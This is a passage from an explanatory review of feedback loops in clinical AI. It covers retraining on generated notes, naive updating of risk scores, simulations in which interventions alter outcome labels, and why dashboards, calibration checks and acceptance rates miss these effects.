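The experiment was far from ordinary practice. Even the model trained on real summaries was so poor that physicians rewrote more than half of its work, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using it. The researchers also did not train the next model on the edited summaries, although a hospital would normally put the corrected text in its records.

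Most of the text experiments used versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, but the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also deteriorated. The GPT-2 reports were not based on real patients, because the model wrote each one from a single opening word. A scribe works from a real consultation, which supplies new information every time. The X-ray experiment suggests that real input may not prevent deterioration, but only when every report the model learns from is synthetic and uncorrected.

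He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated their loop and that contamination may be slower in practice. Their tests of possible remedies are more relevant to hospitals because they mixed real and generated text. These tests used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. Perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 at the start, and the table gives its value at the fourth generation.

| Training text in each generation | Perplexity on real reports (lower is better) |
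|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

Adding more synthetic text made the problem worse, but a training mix with 25% real reports prevented nearly all of the deterioration on this measure. He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that 50% to 75% may be necessary, partly because the models' output remained repetitive. With 25% real reports, the generated text had a vocabulary of only 43 words, compared with 62 when all the training text was synthetic.

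The researchers raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 by keeping the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favouring the most unusual real reports, which are more likely to contain rare findings. A hospital could copy this method only if it had recorded which text the software wrote.

Real text can also be poor training data. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a medical chatbot on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese primary care. In tests on 300 simulated patients, the copy offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. Experts rated its diagnoses at 2.47 out of 5, against 4.67 for the original chatbot. The copy had learnt to take the same shortcuts as rushed doctors. Removing generated text from the records would therefore not guarantee better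 training data.

### How much drafted text survives review

The amount of generated text in the record depends on how many notes the software drafts and how much of each draft the doctor keeps. If a scribe drafts half of a hospital's notes and doctors leave 80% of that text unchanged, 40% of the hospital's new text comes from the model. If a developer keeps adding each year's notes to a dataset that began with ten years of human-written ones, a quarter of the text will be generated after about 17 years. If the developer trains only on the latest year's notes, 40% of the text is generated from the first year.

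Better drafts could increase the share of generated text, because doctors have less reason to rewrite them. The text they keep will usually be more accurate too, so a high share doesn't necessarily indicate harm. Omissions are the greater danger. In the X-ray experiment, reports got worse mainly because the model omitted real findings, while its rate of invented content stayed at about 20%. As with missed cancers, omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember the consultation to notice that a symptom is missing. If researchers later take their labels from the note, the missing symptom will count as absent.

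Tao and colleagues looked for generated content in real notes. They ran a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter with patients who had used PreA alone than with patients who had not used it.

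To find out whether the specialists had adopted PreA's content, the researchers took 576 notes on patients who had used it and 300 on patients who had not. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the groups apart and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of notes it labelled as PreA that were correct with the share of all PreA notes it found, was 0.57. A coin toss would score about the same, because about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

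This is good evidence that PreA did not have a large effect on the notes. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to stop them from copying it into the record, which explains the result. It shows that keeping AI text out of the record system can limit its effect on notes. An ambient scribe, however, drafts the note itself, so the result is little help in estimating how much of a scribe's draft stays in the final version.

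The test could also have missed smaller effects, because it used only about 290 notes and many of the physicians' notes had blank sections. In the PreA groups, the notes agreed with the chatbot on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining cases had no diagnosis to compare. This agreement does not show that the chatbot influenced the specialists, because a specialist who had never seen its report might have reached the same diagnosis.

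There are reasons to expect a different result when the draft is already in the reply box. Tao and colleagues tested for copying partly because of concerns raised by Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiment on AI-drafted answers to patients' messages. The annotation studies raise a similar concern, since people who saw a suggested label often kept it. But accepting a label takes one click, whereas a doctor has to sign a note and may need to rely on it at the next visit, so the rates could be quite different.

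PreA may not stay separate from patient records. Experts rated its reports as more complete and relevant than the specialists' notes, and Tao and colleagues suggest that hospitals with gaps in their records could use the reports as documentation aids. That would probably fill many of the blank sections, but it would also put the chatbot's text into the records.

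## What retraining on the altered data does to the next version

Retraining a risk score on records from a hospital that already uses it changes what the score estimates. The first version learned from patients whose doctors had no score, so it estimates risk under ordinary care. The second version learns from patients whose doctors saw the first version's scores and acted on them, so it estimates risk under care guided by the first version. When the hospital replaces the first version with the second, patients no longer get the care on which the new estimates are based.

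Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. In their notation, X stands for what the hospital knows about a patient and Y for the outcome:

first version: ρ₀(X) = E[Y | X]

second version: ρ₁(X) = E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The term do(ρ₀(X)) means that someone calculated the first score and gave it to a person who could act on it. If nobody acts on the score, the term makes no difference and naive updating is harmless. Liley and colleagues give the example of a heart surgery score that doctors use only to tell patients their prognosis.

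Retraining on altered data can mislead in the same way as repeating a flu risk assessment after a vaccination campaign. The first assessment, in an unvaccinated population, shows that flu is dangerous, so many people get vaccinated. A later assessment shows much less flu, and anyone who ignores the vaccine's effect may conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary.

Retraining can make a score underestimate the risk linked to a single input. Suppose a score for emergency admissions links a certain drug to higher risk. Doctors see the scores in January and take patients off the drug. If the next version is trained to predict the year's admissions from January's prescriptions, its data will include few admissions among people listed as taking the drug, and it will underestimate the drug's danger.

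### Scores that settle and scores that swing

With repeated retraining, each version's score depends on the one before:

new score = h(old score)

The function h covers everything between a score and the recorded outcome, including how doctors respond and how well the treatment works. Liley and colleagues assume that doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so a higher old score leads to a lower new one. Retraining then leaves exactly one score unchanged. If the slope of h stays between 0 and −1, each version's score is closer to that one than the previous version's was. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the versions end up alternating between two values, unless the first one starts at the unchanged score.

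Take a group of patients whose untreated risk is 40%, and suppose that the doctors' response cuts this risk by k times the score:

new score = 0.40 × (1 − k × old score)

With k = 1, a score of 40% leads to care that cuts the risk by 40%, and the slope is −0.4. With k = 2.5, the same score leads to care that removes all the risk, and the slope is −1. In the last column of the table, doctors instead treat all patients with a score of 30% or more and no others, and treatment cuts the risk by 40%.

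| Version | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2.5 | Score with a 30% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 27.8% | 0% | 24% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 40% | 40% |

With k = 1, the score settles near 29%. That forecast is accurate for patients whose doctors see it, but a doctor who reads it as the risk if nothing is done will underestimate that risk by 11 percentage points. Suppose the hospital also reserves high-dependency beds for patients who score at least 30%, but has too few of these beds to affect the records much. A patient in the group modelled here would qualify under version 1, not under version 2, barely under version 3, and not under any later version, although the illness was the same throughout.

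With k = 2.5, the patient's risk depends on which version the hospital is running. Under odd-numbered versions, doctors treat the patient and the risk falls to zero. Even-numbered versions give a score of 0%, so doctors do nothing and the risk is 40%. Each version's score exactly matches the risk among the patients in its training data but is far off for the next patients it scores.

Few treatments remove a 40% risk, so such swings should be rare when doctors adjust care gradually. But a fixed cut-off can cause them even with an ordinary treatment, as the last column shows. Version 1 puts the patients above the cut-off, and treatment lowers their recorded risk to 24%. Version 2 then puts them below the cut-off, so they get no treatment and their risk returns to 40%. This happens whenever the cut-off lies between the treated and untreated risk. Many hospital alerts use a cut-off, but the proof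 by Liley and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that care changes smoothly with the score.

In all three examples, patients do worse than if the hospital had kept version 1. With k = 1, version 1 would leave 240 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, while retraining leaves about 286 once the scores have settled. With the cut-off, retraining leaves an average of 320 instead of 240. But version 1 also leads to more treatment, which costs money and has side effects. Liley and colleagues therefore define the goal as preventing as many bad outcomes as possible within a fixed budget, and they show by counterexample that naive updating can miss this goal even when the scores settle. Still, a hospital cannot keep version 1 forever, because its patients and treatments change.

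### Why a stable and accurate model may not be a good one

In performative prediction, a model is called stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the data respond smoothly to each version. A stable model may not be the optimal one, which has the lowest error once in use. The optimal model is usually much harder to find because researchers must know how the data would respond to models nobody has used.

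Even a model that is optimal in this sense could be bad for patients, because optimal here means having the lowest error. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of the outcome without treatment and a 5% risk with it, and doctors treat only if the model predicts the outcome. Predicting the outcome would be right only 5% of the time, because the patient would be treated, while predicting no outcome would be right 40% of the time. The more accurate model therefore predicts no outcome, and the patient goes untreated.

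*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations in which accuracy sometimes improved dramatically when the model could take account of the prediction it was about to make. But a model that maximises accuracy may still lead to too much or too little treatment.

Naive updating can also make a better model look worse. In an example by Liley and colleagues, a crude model that sorts patients into two risk groups has an average error of 0.124. Its replacement, a logistic regression, would have an average error of 0.056 if nobody had acted on the crude model's scores. When people do act on them, the replacement's error rises to 0.197, so a hospital might reject it. The response to the scores in this example is extreme, with a risk factor rising by 1.8 standard deviations in a patient scored at 20%, as if care had moved to someone else. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but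 not that it is common.

Liley and colleagues also assume that each version learns only from the latest records. Pooling old and new records can stop the swings. With k = 2.5, a second version that learned from equal numbers of patients before and after launch would give a score of 20%, the average of the 40% risk before launch and the 0% risk after it. Doctors responding to that score would halve the risk from 40% to 20%, so later versions would keep giving a score of 20%, which is only half the untreated risk.

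Theoretical work suggests that altered data can still be useful. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model's results in a sample carry over to a wider population when both react to its predictions. They find that retraining on a distorted sample can improve the mathematical guarantees on this. But they also find a trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning from it, both of which hospitals want to do.

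### When false alarms become recorded deaths

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested retraining in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using real records and simulated clinicians. The records covered 31,269 intensive care stays of at least 48 hours at Beth Israel Deaconess, and about 10% of these patients died. The study started from Challen and colleagues' example of a mistaken switch to palliative care.

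Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. The current model predicts which patients in a new batch will die.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulated clinician follows the prediction with a certain probability, which the researchers call trust. The patient's label then changes from "survived" to "died".
3. All other labels stay the same.
4. The researchers update the model on these labels and reset its threshold to restore the chosen false positive rate, usually 20%.

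Adam and colleagues assume that a patient who is going to die will die whatever the model predicts, so only false alarms change a label. They measured the results on separate patients whose labels the model could not affect.

The damage builds up quickly because most patients survive. If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a model with a 20% false positive rate will wrongly flag 180 of them. If clinicians always follow the model, the records will show 280 deaths instead of 100.

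Resetting the threshold does not solve the problem. The 720 patients still recorded as survivors all scored below the old threshold. To flag 20% of them, the researchers would have to lower the threshold enough to flag another 144. If they used only the newest records and the ranking of patients stayed the same, the model would flag 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived without it. Its real false positive rate would be 36%, but the rate calculated from the records would still be 20%. Leaving the threshold alone made the effect larger in the simulation, probably because the model's scores rose with the number of recorded deaths.

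With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the updates continued, while the AUROC of a logistic regression model hardly changed. The size of the rise depended heavily on whether the researchers refit the model completely or updated it with a single step of gradient descent, a small adjustment to the model's weights that reduces its error.

| Type of update | Records used | Rise in false positive rate |
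|---|---|---|
| Single step | Latest batch only | Largest |
| Complete refit | Past year only | Among the largest |
| Single step | All records since launch | Sharp at first, then close to a refit on all records |
| Single step or complete refit | All records, including the original training set | Smallest |

The original training set helps because the model had no influence on its labels. This result conflicts with advice from Nestor and colleagues, who studied how models performed after the same hospital changed its record system in 2008. They favoured refitting on the past year alone because it adapted fastest, but in a feedback loop this approach also picks up the altered labels fastest. In another of Adam and colleagues' tests, a model updated yearly did better than one trained only on 1996–1997 data when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

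Lower trust in the model slowed the rise in false positives. Adam and colleagues also let trust fall as the model got worse, which helped with XGBoost but not with random forests. The simulated clinicians' trust depended on the false positive rate measured on unaltered labels, which real clinicians would not have. Real clinicians may also lose trust more slowly, since physicians in the drug-sensitivity experiments kept believing a meaningless label after seeing every outcome.

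The researchers then tried three ways of removing suspect records before updating the model. Removing every patient the model had flagged worked best. Removing recorded deaths at random, until the death rate returned to its old level, worked nearly as well. Removing the flagged patients with the least confident predictions worked worst.

These remedies may not work as well elsewhere. Removing flagged patients improved the AUROC even when there was no feedback loop, so altered labels cannot explain all of the benefit. Random removal assumes that the true death rate has not changed, and it leaves many altered labels in place. In the 1,000-patient example, it would remove 180 of the 280 recorded deaths, and only about 36 of the remaining 100 deaths would have happened anyway.

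Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. Its harshest assumption is that a patient always dies if the clinician follows a false alarm. On a simple artificial dataset, the model eventually recovered as more unaltered records accumulated.

### When prevented deaths weaken the next version

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues objected that this earlier simulation assumed unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. They simulated models that mostly work as intended, using data on 130,000 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a peer-reviewed version in 2023.

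The effective intervention rate measures a model's influence as the share of its correct warnings that lead staff to prevent the outcome. If a model correctly warns that 100 patients will die without intervention and the rate is 0.05, five of them survive because of the warning, and their labels change from "died" to "survived".

To study retraining, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a mortality model on one period and simulated its use in the next by changing labels. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, keeping the earlier label changes. After each update, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of deaths.

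ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the mortality model in the published study lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. In the preprint, an effective intervention rate of only 0.05 lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. For every 1,000 survivors, the model would raise 730 false alarms instead of 560. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the recursion predicts, and their performance roughly stabilised after two or three rounds.

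Most of the drop in specificity occurred at the lowest intervention rate. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.41 at a rate of 0.5.

The simulation also allowed for neglect, which may help explain this. It relabelled as "died" 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive. If 10% of patients die and specificity is 0.44, neglect adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as warnings prevent at a rate of 0.05. Because the neglected patients had looked healthy, a model that must catch 90% of all deaths needs a lower threshold and will flag many more survivors. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also harmed models when they left neglect out, but neglect may still account for much of the steep loss at the lowest rate.

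One fix is to give the model an extra input that shows whether staff have acted on a prediction for the patient. Another is to exclude from the training data any patients whose predictions staff acted on. In tests on a retrained mortality model, these fixes mostly restored the AUPRC, a measure of how well a model finds the patients with the outcome without raising too many false alarms. They did not restore specificity.

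Both fixes have weaknesses. Models retrained with the extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Removing patients leaves fewer deaths to learn from and takes out patients whose risk the model had recognised correctly. Both fixes also require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Without one, a hospital might have to discard every flagged patient. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that using only patients who had a score but no treatment is not enough either, and proposes a hold-out set of patients who never receive a score.

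### Damage to other models

A model can also alter the data that developers use to build a model for a different outcome. For example, acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can lead to death, so an alert that helps staff prevent the injury may also prevent a death. Developers may then build a mortality model using the record of a patient who had dangerous test results but survived.

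Vaid and colleagues used Mount Sinai data to simulate retraining on altered data. The mortality model's training set contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury.

| Effective intervention rate of the kidney model | Deaths changed to survivals | AUPRC of the mortality model | Specificity of the mortality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
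| 0.5 | 185 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The mortality model's AUROC fell by at most 0.03. ACP Internist reports that specificity fell by 8% to 15% in the published study. The two fixes helped to varying degrees when the kidney model had little influence, but made no noticeable difference when it had a lot.

This damage is smaller than that from retraining, but several models can add to it, since alerts for sepsis or pneumonia may prevent some of the same deaths. The damage is also harder to avoid. Locking the kidney model does not help, because it will still affect the data for the mortality model, whose developers may not know the kidney alert was in use.

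Two models can interfere with each other even without retraining. Suppose that at 8 a.m. one model predicts a patient's risk of kidney injury and another predicts the risk of death. At 9 a.m. a doctor responds to the kidney prediction by giving fluids and stopping a drug that can harm the kidneys. The prediction of death was based on the patient's condition before these changes, so it may no longer apply.

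In the simulation of this problem, the intervention rate was the share of correct warnings that led to a change in care, whether or not the outcome changed. At a rate of 0.1, clashes invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053. At 0.75, they invalidated 5,841 and 6,962, respectively.

Vaid and colleagues also measured effective accuracy, the share of all predictions that were both still valid and correct. At the higher rate, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. The published study reports relative losses of 1% to 28%. These losses are partly due to the definition, because the simulation counts a prediction as invalid once another model has changed the patient's care, even if the prediction would have proved correct. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all relevant predictions after each change in care.

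### Why the two simulations change labels in opposite directions

Adam and colleagues change recorded outcomes from survival to death, while Vaid and colleagues mainly change them from death to survival, because the two groups assume different things about what doctors do after a prediction.

The same model could have either effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model's influence, and the model flags 70 of them along with 180 patients who would survive.

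| Doctors' response to half of the flags | Labels that change | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| They withdraw treatment, and the patients die | 90 from "survived" to "died" | 190 |
| They add treatment, and the patients survive | 35 from "died" to "survived" | 65 |

The next version will tend to overestimate risk in the first row, which is a positive feedback loop, and underestimate it in the second, which is a negative one.

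False alarms increased in both simulations, but for different reasons. In the one by Adam and colleagues, the model learned to predict more deaths. In the one by Vaid and colleagues, dangerous measurements became a less reliable sign of death, so the researchers had to accept more false alarms to keep catching 90% of recorded deaths. A hospital that kept its old threshold might instead miss more patients, because the model's scores would be lower.

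Vaid and colleagues' assumptions better fit alerts about treatable conditions, which probably include most of the warnings hospitals use. Adam and colleagues' assumptions are more relevant to scores that doctors use to limit treatment.

### Whether anyone has observed a full loop

These studies rely on proofs and simulations. It is hard to find a documented case in which researchers tracked a clinical model from launch, through changes in care and records, to a retrained version that was worse as a result. Trials have shown some of these steps separately, such as the extra diagnoses after AI readings of electrocardiograms. Models have also failed in real use, but often because of outside events. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, which changed how often they were triggered.

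The closest real case may be SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. GPs can see their patients' scores and may offer closer follow-up to those at high risk, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* presents the fourth version, built from 2013–2018 records of about 4.8 million residents. If GPs were acting on an earlier version in those years, the training data include its effects.

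The fourth version ranked patients better than previous scores, was better calibrated and remained stable over three years. These results do not rule out a feedback loop, because a score that had settled below the untreated risk could also look accurate and stable. But there is no direct evidence of a loop, and any effect may be small because emergency admissions have many causes besides a GP's response to a score.

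Loops are hard to observe partly because hospitals retrain models slowly. It takes at least three versions to see whether a score is swinging. At the past pace of updates, that could take a few years for QRISK but decades for EuroSCORE. A loop that settles may also leave little to see. In the example with k = 1, scores from the third version onwards differ by less than 3 percentage points.

Other changes can also hide the effect. Liley and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether an older model's errors come from a change in the patients or from the model's own influence. A new version may use different inputs or a different statistical method, and treatment rules can change. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk who might be treated when the treatment threshold is 10% but not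 after it rises to 15%.

Researchers would also need to know which predictions staff saw and acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals start tracking the patients whose care a prediction has affected. When an outside company retrains the model, researchers would also need the company's records, because the hospital may not know which patients' data the company used or how the formula changed.

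## Why dashboards and vendor reports miss these effects

Most US hospitals with predictive models evaluate or monitor at least some of them after launch. The usual checks compare a model's scores with the outcomes in patient records. But the model may have changed those outcomes, and the checks usually leave out what clinicians did between the score and the outcome.

### What a dashboard shows

Stanford's DEPLOYR software includes a good example of a hospital dashboard. The software stores each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the model's inputs, and later adds the outcome. According to Corbin and colleagues, staff can then track the model's AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration over time, for all patients or for one demographic group. They can also see whether the average inputs or outcomes have shifted.

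Monitoring of this kind can reveal real problems. When Stanford ran its 12 blood-test models for five weeks without showing doctors the predictions, all of them ranked patients less well than they had on historical records. The AUROC for abnormal sodium, for example, was 0.71 instead of 0.79. A feedback loop could not have caused the drop, because doctors never saw the models' output. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the data had drifted, that some inputs were not available in real time, or that the live data differed slightly from the historical data.

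Guan and colleagues describe two common kinds of automatic check. One raises an alarm when performance falls too far below its level at validation:

current performance < performance at validation − allowed drop

If the AUROC was 0.80 at validation and the allowed drop is 0.05, the alarm goes off below 0.75. Only a fall can trigger it, so it would not go off in the radiotherapy example, where the AUROC rose because more patients died. It could, however, go off for a septic shock alert that prevented cases.

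The other check tests whether the mix of inputs, P(X), has changed. If doctors start to treat high-risk patients sooner, new patients still arrive with the same ages and vital signs, so P(X) on arrival stays the same while the probability of each outcome given those inputs, P(Y | X), changes. Comparing the model's current scores with its old ones doesn't reveal this change either, because a locked model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

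The results of a calibration check depend on how finely staff divide the patients. Davis and colleagues warn that the ratio of observed to expected cases can hide errors at particular levels of risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts 10 cases among 100 low-risk patients and 40 among 100 high-risk patients. Nurses then spend more time with the high-risk group, where cases fall to 30, and less with the low-risk group, where cases rise to 20. The total is still 50, so the ratio stays at 1.0 even though the model's predictions are now too high for one group and too low for the other.

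| Item on the dashboard | Part of the loop it does not show |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Whether treatment changed the outcomes, or whether retraining raised every score |
| Calibration | Whether cases fell because care improved or because the scores were too high |
| Number of alerts | Whether anyone read the alerts or followed them |
| Share of alerts accepted | Whether clinicians were right to accept them, and how well they would have done alone |
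| Changes in inputs | Changes in how doctors treat, test or label patients with the same inputs |

### When every score rises

Suppose four patients without a disease have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and two patients with the disease have scores of 0.30 and 0.40. An alert goes off at 0.20 or above, so both sick patients and one healthy patient get an alert. If every score rises by 0.10, the healthy patients score 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, and three of the four get a false alarm.

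The AUROC is 1.0 both before and after the rise, because the sick patient scores higher than the healthy one in all eight pairs both times. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, retraining similarly produced more and more false alarms while the AUROC of one model hardly changed.

Staff would notice the number of alerts rising from three to five, but they might conclude that the ward had sicker patients. A simple calibration check could even reassure them, because the six scores add up to 1.25 expected cases before the rise and 1.85 after it, which is closer to the true number of two. The false positive rate does reveal the problem if the labels are accurate.

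An update can also raise a model's AUROC while introducing new mistakes. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which an update increases the number of correctly ordered patient pairs from 26 to 28 out of 30, but gets one of the original 26 wrong. Clinicians who had learnt to trust the score for patients like these may be slow to notice the mistake, and a dashboard that reports only the improvement won't alert them to it.

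### Why checking only untreated patients misleads

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "confounding medical interventions" for treatments that a risk score prompts and that change the outcome used to check the score. One example is TREWS, a sepsis alert that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. The alert led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner.

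Checking the model only in patients who received standard care would test it mostly on those with low scores, because doctors tend to intervene when scores are high. The mix of patients receiving standard care also changes as doctors' trust in the model changes.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of shock and another 1,000 a 50% risk. Both scores are exactly right under standard care. The hospital counts a 50% score as a prediction of shock and a 10% score as a prediction of no shock. In the first year, doctors treat 20% of the high-scoring patients, chosen at random. In the second year, they trust the model more and treat 80%.

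| | Untreated patients with a 10% score | Untreated patients with a 50% score | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000, of whom 100 have shock | 800, of whom 400 have shock | 28% | 0.75 |
| Year 2 | 1,000, of whom 100 have shock | 200, of whom 100 have shock | 17% | 0.70 |

The model and the disease are the same in both years, yet the model seems to have become more accurate when judged by its share of wrong predictions and less accurate when judged by its AUROC. The rate of shock at each score stays constant, at 10% in one group and 50% in the other. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the outcome rate among untreated patients with a given score, rather than a single figure for all untreated patients.

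### A monitor that adds up small surprises

Feng and colleagues' monitor is a version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. It works as follows:

1. Staff collect the scores and outcomes of an initial group of untreated patients and estimate how often the outcome occurs at each score.
2. For each new untreated patient, the software subtracts the expected risk from what happened. If the expected risk was 20%, a patient who has the outcome counts as +0.8 and a patient who does not counts as −0.2.
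3. The software adds up these differences from every possible starting point to the present and keeps the largest total, whether positive or negative. It tries every starting point because nobody knows when a change might have begun.
4. It then simulates many alternative histories with the same patients and scores, but with outcomes drawn at random from the risks estimated so far. It sets a limit that only a chosen share of these histories would exceed.
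5. If the real total exceeds the limit, the software raises an alarm. Otherwise it updates its estimates and waits for the next patient.

If ten patients each have an expected risk of 20% and two of them have the outcome, the differences between outcomes and expected risks add up to zero. If four have it, the total is +2. The full method also weights each difference by the patient's score, which helps it detect changes that mainly affect patients with high or low scores. Because the simulated histories use the scores of the patients who went untreated, the limit adjusts when doctors start to treat a different mix of patients.

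The method works if treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same underlying risk. It can also work if their risks differ, as long as the difference stays constant. For example, if doctors treat the patients who look sickest, untreated patients with a 50% score might have a 40% risk. If everyone's risk then rises by 10 percentage points, theirs rises to 50%, and the monitor can still detect the change.

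A model's decline is harder to detect when doctors change how they choose whom to treat. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on a factor missing from the data just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had started to fail. But Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a failing tool before any monitor does, so a milder version of this shift seems quite possible.

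Doctors' trust in the model also affects how quickly monitoring can detect a change in risk. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who overtrusted the model, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change affected mainly high-risk patients, overtrust greatly delayed the alarm because so few of those patients went untreated. For example, if a hospital sees 100 high-risk patients a month and needs 100 untreated ones to detect a change, detection takes two months when doctors treat half of them and 20 months when they treat 95%. When the change also affected low-risk patients, overtrust made little difference and may even have led to an earlier alarm.

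Feng and colleagues also tried the monitor on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They built a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs. The method can therefore detect a shift in real records, but no doctor had used the model, so the analysis did not test a live feedback loop.

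### What acceptance rates leave out

Hospitals can also count how often clinicians accept or override a model's alerts. A high acceptance rate may mean that clinicians have good reason to trust the model, or that they have automation bias. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 80 are correct, and both have an acceptance rate of 80%. Staff on the first ward accept the 80 correct alerts and reject the 20 wrong ones. Staff on the second accept four in five of each kind without checking, which means they accept 64 correct alerts and 16 wrong ones.

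To tell the wards apart, the hospital needs to know which alerts were correct, but its records may not show this reliably. The orders that follow a false sepsis alert can themselves produce a sepsis label, so staff who accepted wrong alerts may seem to have been right.

Accepting a suggestion does not prove that it influenced the doctor, either. In the Madrid trial, doctors often made the same errors as the assistant even when its suggestions were hidden. Doctors may also override an alert they agree with, for example by dismissing a correct sepsis alert because the patient is already on antibiotics. When a model misses a patient, there is no alert to accept or override, so errors of omission do not affect the rate.

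Trends are no easier to interpret. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS in which clinicians' likelihood of interacting with an alert depended on their earlier interactions with it. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% in a year, staff may have found that the alerts are reliable, or they may be accepting them without checking.

Dashboards do not show clinicians' unaided skill because the software is running whenever the hospital measures performance. In the earlier example of 300 patients with an adenoma, the software marked 240 and the endoscopist found 30 of the other 60, for a total of 270. Suppose an upgraded version marks 260, and the endoscopist, now less vigilant, finds only 10 of the other 40. The total is still 270, so the hospital's detection rate is unchanged, but the endoscopist now finds a quarter of the adenomas the software misses instead of half. The Polish researchers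 could look for such a loss only because their centres switched the software off on some days.

### When nobody records who saw a score

DEPLOYR stores predictions with their times and inputs, but the stored data that Corbin and colleagues describe do not include who saw a prediction or what they did about it. In the septic shock example, the model looks wrong because the hospital has only the total. A log of who acted on the alerts would let the hospital check the untreated patients separately and find that the model was right.

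Patient records include treatments but often not the reasons for them. A patient might receive fluids as part of standard care or because of an alert. Feng and colleagues assume that a hospital can clearly separate additional treatment from standard care, but acknowledge that this may not always be possible.

What a log can record depends on how the software displays the score. Corbin and colleagues describe showing it as a column in the list of patients, which a doctor may or may not look at, or using it to trigger an alert that interrupts the doctor's work. The hospital can record the doctor's response to an alert, but with a column it may know only that the score was on the screen. It can't tell from either log whether the score caused the treatment, because the doctor might have been about to order it anyway.

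### What Epic's first sepsis model detected

Vendors' reports can have the same gaps, and hospitals often know less about how vendors calculated the figures. The Epic sepsis model is probably the best-studied example. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals.

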